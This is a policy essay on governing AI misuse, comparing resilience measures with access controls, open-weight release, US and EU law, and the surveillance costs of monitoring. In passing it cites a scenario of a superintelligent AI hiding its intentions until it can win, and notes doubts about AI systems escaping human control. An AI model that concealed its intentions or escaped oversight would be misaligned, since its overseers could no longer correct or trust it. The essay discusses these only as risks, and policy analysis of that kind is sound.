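Most proposals for governing AI either limit the harm a capable model can do in anyone's hands or work only as long as somebody controls who has the model. Anthropic's refusal to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance was of the second kind, and the department had another supplier within a day. A law against buying Americans' location records without a warrant would apply to the department whichever model it used.

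### Measures that work whoever holds the model

Limits on collecting and selling data keep records away from every model, because a model can't reconstruct someone's weekly journeys from location records that nobody kept. California's Delete Act, for example, lets residents use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their personal data. Such laws reduce brokers' revenue and deprive police of evidence they could have bought. They don't protect records that others have already copied or information that people publish about themselves.

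Legal limits on state surveillance restrain the organisations that hold the most data. A legislature could require a warrant before an agency buys records in bulk or runs a model over messages it has already collected. Some investigations would take longer and a few would fail. Enforcement is the harder problem, since officials can use a model on a classified network without outsiders seeing how, so the law would need inspectors who can read the logs. It would not restrain foreign governments.

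Faster patching protects people from anyone who uses a known flaw. Governments can pay the maintainers of important free software, and manufacturers can install updates automatically. But untested updates can break equipment such as hospital scanners, and somebody has to replace the old routers that no longer get updates.

Post-quantum cryptography replaces the encryption that future quantum computers could break, and the new standards also lack the weaknesses that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found in December. The main expense is finding the old algorithms in every program, card reader and router. Each month of delay lets anyone recording encrypted messages collect more that they could later read.

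Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing them with the sequences of dangerous viruses and checking who the customer is. Because screening applies to physical inputs, it works equally well against someone with a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. It delays some legitimate research and makes biologists disclose what they are working on, and a single supplier that doesn't screen can undo much of the benefit.

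None of these measures depends on restricting who can use a model, so they would be worth having even if the strong version of the claim were true and the outcome were the same whoever controlled AGI.

### Measures that depend on control

| Measure | How it works | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Developers need official permission to train or release a strong model | Delay, expense that small developers can least afford, and government power over research | The moderate version, with few capable developers beyond the law's reach |
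| Gated access | The developer admits only vetted users | Uninvited defenders wait, and users give up some privacy | The moderate version, with substitutes arriving after defenders have acted |
| Security for weights | The developer makes the file hard to steal or leak | Expensive precautions and slower research | The moderate version, with theft quicker than building a similar model |
| Export controls | A government restricts who abroad can get chips, computing time or models | Lost sales and checks on customers | The moderate version, with strong models still needing scarce chips |
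| Release rules | Developers must test, wait or get approval before publishing weights | People who need a private copy wait or go without | The weak version is false for that model |

All five measures make sense only if the strong version is false. Most fit the moderate version, on which control affects when disruption comes and whom it hurts. But anyone who expects them to keep a capability from criminals permanently has to reject the moderate version too.

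How long a control stays effective depends on what it targets. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A frontier target is whichever models are strongest at the time. Training them takes a huge cluster of chips, so a government can find the few developers involved. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, and reproducing it gets cheaper every year.

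Toner compares the second case to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive and catch fewer people. Criminal misuse of AI mostly depends on fixed capabilities, so Toner expects a lasting ban on their spread to become more intrusive and less effective too.

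### Adaptation buffers

Toner would use the adaptation buffer to prepare. This is the limited period when people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI but criminals can't yet do it. Governments could use it to train the operators of power and water systems, build the newest models' capabilities into ordinary security products, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Toner also suggests preparing for biological threats by stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease better, and developing vaccines that work against many related viruses.

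The buffer can be longer than the capability lag because it begins when someone can forecast the capability clearly, which may be before any model has it. Governments can therefore lengthen the buffer by slowing the capability's spread or by forecasting it earlier. If testers clearly forecast a hacking skill three months before a closed model first had it, a six-month lag would give defenders nine months.

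Forecasts can be wrong. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known viruses had already begun, partly because OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of giving such help. The trial by Hong and colleagues then found that models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to novices' success at the central laboratory tasks. A premature warning does little damage if it leads to stockpiling masks, which would be useful in any pandemic, but more if it leads to banning a model.

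Toner admits that the strategy could fail if several new threats arrive within a few years, or if somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The second case would leave no buffer. Toner also limits the argument to human misuse and is less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for deciding how to use the time available. It traces harm through five stages: the development of a capability, its spread, its use, the first damage and the wider consequences. Licensing and gated access act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the last three, once the capability exists and has spread.

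A criminal might use a model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can help avoid the attack by making staff names and addresses harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval to open the most sensitive files. It can remedy a successful theft by keeping false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign buyer doesn't know which designs to trust. Bernardi and colleagues compare this mix of measures with climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and build flood defences.

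Remedies work much better for some harms than for others. A power company with spare transformers can restore supply after an attack, but no one can make a stalker forget an address. Privacy policy therefore has to focus mostly on preventing exposure, which mainly means keeping less data.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Some researchers think adaptation is too weak for the worst threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose plan Toner summarises, want to keep AI that could cause a catastrophe away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They propose tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards that stop models from helping with attacks. This plan is separate from their proposals on rivalry between great powers. They focus on prevention because a single successful attack might kill millions of people, which no repair programme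 could put right.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reply that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so governments that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open weights, then hosted access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They add that a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat all these restrictions, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared for it.

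They also point to the 1990s, the last time the US government tried to restrict powerful software. The government put export controls on encryption, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later reversed most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The example is a fair warning about overreach, but encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that can write exploits is useful for attack as well as defense.

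Kapoor and Narayanan base their case for resilience on the history of tools that automatically search programs for flaws. These tools have long worked at a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders had better access to their own systems and gained the advantage, but only after a painful period in which teenagers could take down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend such testing to schools, hospitals and power grids, and to pay people who report flaws in other systems as well as in technology companies' products.

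Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who objects that AI is different because new dangers can emerge that even its developers didn't foresee. They accept that the change won't be smooth, and that restricting access may help in the short run. They also explain that resilience gets so little money because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. This is a serious weakness in their own position, because a plan that depends on competent government may leave a small hospital no safer than a ban that doesn't work.

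Funding for repairs would make any period of restricted access more useful, because volunteers already can't repair flaws as fast as models find them. Without that funding, restricting access mostly postpones attacks.

The case for nonproliferation is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can ship a fix in days, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and produce even when everything goes well. Dangerous biological knowledge is also easier to filter out of training data than hacking skill, so it is reasonable to hold it back for longer.

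On hacking, the security researcher Joshua Saxe takes nearly the opposite view from Hendrycks and colleagues. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models makes us less safe* (2026), he argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more chips, and can check software before releasing it. He also argues that skilled attackers gain less from AI than defenders do because they could already break into almost any organisation. Saxe wants the strongest closed models sold widely with monitoring. He also wants American developers to publish stronger open models, so that other democracies don't depend on Chinese models that run commands on their servers.

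Saxe wants the security industry to concentrate on clearing its "tech debt", meaning old software with known flaws, accounts without a second login step, and networks where an intruder who gets into one machine can reach all the others. The NCSC's view that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of the autumn's AI-driven attacks supports that advice.

Other parts of the argument look weaker than they did in July. Saxe wrote that attackers were unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because providers would monitor and block them, but the NCSC found attackers using illegal resellers of hosted models as well as cheap open ones. The NCSC also expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Defenders who take months to install an update gain little from having more chips and people.

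### Open weights, disclosure periods and waiting for a disaster

Microsoft and Nvidia led an industry letter in July opposing a ban on open weights. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers can't recall them or easily trace altered copies. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. They ask the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and base protections on demonstrated harms. Google, which mostly sells closed models, added its name over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

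The break-in at Hugging Face supports much of the letter's case, because the failure happened at a closed developer and the victim needed an open model to investigate it. Waiting for demonstrated harm is harder to defend, because by the time a published model is found to be dangerous, people will already have copies. The argument that defenders need strong models justifies giving them access, which a developer can do without publishing the weights.

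A compromise would be a fixed disclosure period, like the time that people who find a software flaw often give its maker to fix it. A developer whose open model matched or passed the best closed ones would have to offer it as a hosted service for that period before publishing the weights, so that defenders could use it to find flaws and build it into their products. The length would be set in advance, because a regulator who decided case by case might be delayed by procedure or give in to lobbying.

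Zhipu did something similar voluntarily. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, wider hosted access followed, and the weights came last. But the weights came out only two weeks after the model's release, and a good repair can take longer than that to write. A six-month delay would allow time for most repairs, but hospitals that need a private copy would have to wait as well. Criminals could still use the hosted service during the delay, so the provider would have to monitor it. One country's rule would do little if developers elsewhere ignored it.

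The same framework recommends suspending or restricting a release when its risk exceeds what the receiving society can absorb. A model too dangerous for a country whose hospitals run unpatched software may therefore become acceptable once they patch it. This gives supporters of openness a practical reason to fund resilience. But a developer releases the weights to every country at once, including the least prepared.

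In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander predicts that open weights probably won't last, but he opposes putting political effort into banning them now. He argues that voters hate paying to prevent a disaster but demand action after the first small one. He would therefore save pre-emptive campaigns for dangers that give no early warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can win. He thinks criminal hacking does give early warning, because some companies would lose billions of dollars and the government would act long before the internet collapsed.

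Alexander thinks bioterrorism would probably follow the same path, because AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. He raises the strongest objection himself, which is that such attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so there may be no attempts between those two points. He replies that AI will probably also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm people.

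A ban passed after the first disaster would cover the next model but leave the one that caused the disaster in circulation. Investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, so the public could blame the wrong kind of release or none at all. Waiting for a disaster before acting is also poorly suited to protecting privacy. Mass reading of private messages may never produce a single event that shocks anyone, because the people affected usually don't find out.

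### The law in December 2026

American states have so far regulated developers mainly by making them disclose what they do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

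Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places stricter duties on developers whose group revenue exceeds $500 million a year. From 2027, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. From 2028, developers above the revenue threshold must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights, and pay an independent auditor to check every year that they follow it.

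Illinois's fines are small compared with Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York. The two companies together took in about $1 million every five minutes in August. Bad publicity from a failed audit would probably worry them more than the fines.

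The definitions in the Illinois law also leave gaps. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so if a spy copied the weights and no one was hurt, the theft might never be reported. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, so a model that read every message in the state would not qualify. A threshold based on computing power also becomes less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it.

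The European Union's AI Act treats open models more leniently until they become very powerful. Developers of openly licensed general-purpose models can skip some of the technical documents that other developers must prepare, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model, whether its weights are open or closed. The Act doesn't ban publishing the weights, but some of these duties are hard to carry out once the weights are public.

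Congress has not settled on a national AI law. A bipartisan House draft from June would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state laws, but would give developers a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Blocking a release is a form of licensing, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system that licenses weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

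Export law is the most powerful tool the US government already has, but it doesn't suit AI well. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the strongest closed models. It exempted open weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In effect, the rule was based on the weak version of the claim, since controlling a model makes little sense if anyone can download a better one. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

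The June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on a different theory, that access to a hosted model is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the department's use of this theory novel. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, it is unsettled whether a provider has exported anything when a person abroad types a question and gets a reply. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out the odd result that open-weight models have so far escaped such restrictions because nobody can contain them, while the closed models that developers can control face the strictest treatment.

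Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models, but only at the right chokepoints. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) lists chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and technical know-how as chokepoints. All of these matter before a developer publishes a model. Controls on chips can delay the next Kimi model, but they can't affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have.

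In November the department tightened that kind of control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences to supply chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Renting had let those companies get around the ban on buying the chips. The rule also requires licences for exports to five countries where smuggling is a concern, including Malaysia and Singapore. According to an essay in Just Security, such controls may gain time, but they probably can no longer determine who leads in AI when open models let people everywhere build on each other's work.

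### When security measures become surveillance

A provider can enforce a rule about who may use a model only as well as it knows its users. Reddie observes that controlling access pushes companies to monitor their customers, judge their intentions and step in when something looks wrong. The company then does work that the police would need a warrant to do, and it may know more about its customers than the police do.

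Monitoring everyone to catch a few people also produces many false alarms. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning attacks. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand would flag 900 attackers and about 100,000 innocent users. If staff then read the flagged conversations, more than 99 per cent would belong to innocent users. A filter applied only to requests to write exploits would expose far fewer people, because most users never make such a request.

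Controls on computing power have a similar effect. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would bring some foreign use of American data centres under export law, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that this would require stricter identity checks on customers. An essay in Just Security warns that export controls on open models would make developers check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would end open access and do little to prevent domestic misuse. Someone who wanted to run a model privately to keep medical questions from a company would have to identify themselves to the developer before downloading it.

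The measures require very different information about people. Automatic updates require knowing which version of a program a machine runs, chip tracking requires knowing where a machine is, and DNA screening requires knowing what a biologist has ordered. Gated access may require a provider to read everything its customers send. Audits of developers are less intrusive for ordinary users than any of these, because they expose the company's conduct and not its customers' conversations.

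Where monitoring is necessary, the rules for it can be strict. A provider could keep only requests that a filter has flagged, delete them after a fixed period, and refuse to use them for advertising or training. Police could be required to get a warrant to see them. Such rules make investigations harder. For example, if a campaign of attacks comes to light after six months, a provider that deletes its records after 30 days will have lost most of the evidence. But a permanent archive of everyone's requests would be a target for theft.

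Pressure for more surveillance will grow if governments rely mainly on controlling access to AI. As a capability gets cheaper, more people can misuse it, and a government with no other defence must watch all of them. Toner, who rejects lasting nonproliferation partly for this reason, notes that some people in AI safety have openly argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to dangerous technology. A country whose hospitals have good backups and patched software can safely leave more of its citizens unwatched.

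### A six-month buffer under two policies

Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can break into the network equipment that hospitals, water companies and small offices use. Within days the model has found 1,000 serious flaws. An open-weight model with the same skill will appear in 26 weeks.

Under a policy that relies on control, the developer guards the weights closely and gives 200 vetted organisations access to the model. Nobody pays for extra repairs, so manufacturers and volunteers fix 20 flaws a week, and each fix takes nine weeks to reach nearly everyone. Under a policy that relies on adaptation, the developer keeps the weights closed for just as long but gives thousands of vetted defenders access to the model. The government pays for more repair work and requires automatic updates, so programmers fix 35 flaws a week, and each fix reaches nearly everyone in two weeks.

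A fix counts only if people have installed it before attackers get the open model:

flaws closed in time = fixes per week × (weeks in the buffer − weeks to install)

The control policy closes 20 × 17 = 340 flaws in time, and the adaptation policy closes 35 × 24 = 840. The table shows how many stay open if the buffer is shorter or longer than expected.

| Buffer | Flaws still open under the control policy | Flaws still open under the adaptation policy |
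|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 920 | 615 |
| 26 weeks | 660 | 160 |
| 39 weeks | 400 | 0 |

The control policy would need a buffer of 51 weeks to match what the adaptation policy achieves in 26, and open developers have recently caught up in less than 51 weeks. Admitting thousands of defenders makes a leak more likely. But even if a leak cut the adaptation policy's buffer to 22 weeks, 300 flaws would stay open, fewer than under the control policy with a 39-week buffer.

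Both policies still depend on the delay. If the developer had published the weights on the first day, attackers could have used all 1,000 flaws before anyone installed a fix. The calculation also assumes that money can speed up repairs, which may not be true of a program that only two people understand. If repairs stayed at 20 a week and only the updates got faster, 520 flaws would remain open after 26 weeks.

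Hospitals can guard against the remaining flaws by keeping paper procedures and offline backups, and water companies can make sure that staff can work the valves by hand. Owners can disconnect equipment that will never get an update. These steps help even if the open model arrives early, and they don't require knowing who the attacker is.

Neither policy limits how the government uses its own access. An intelligence agency would probably be among the vetted users, and it might want some repairs delayed because every unpatched flaw would give it a way into somebody's network. A law could require agencies to report the flaws they find to the manufacturer and to get a warrant before using one against a citizen. The agency would collect less intelligence, but the hospitals would get their fixes sooner.
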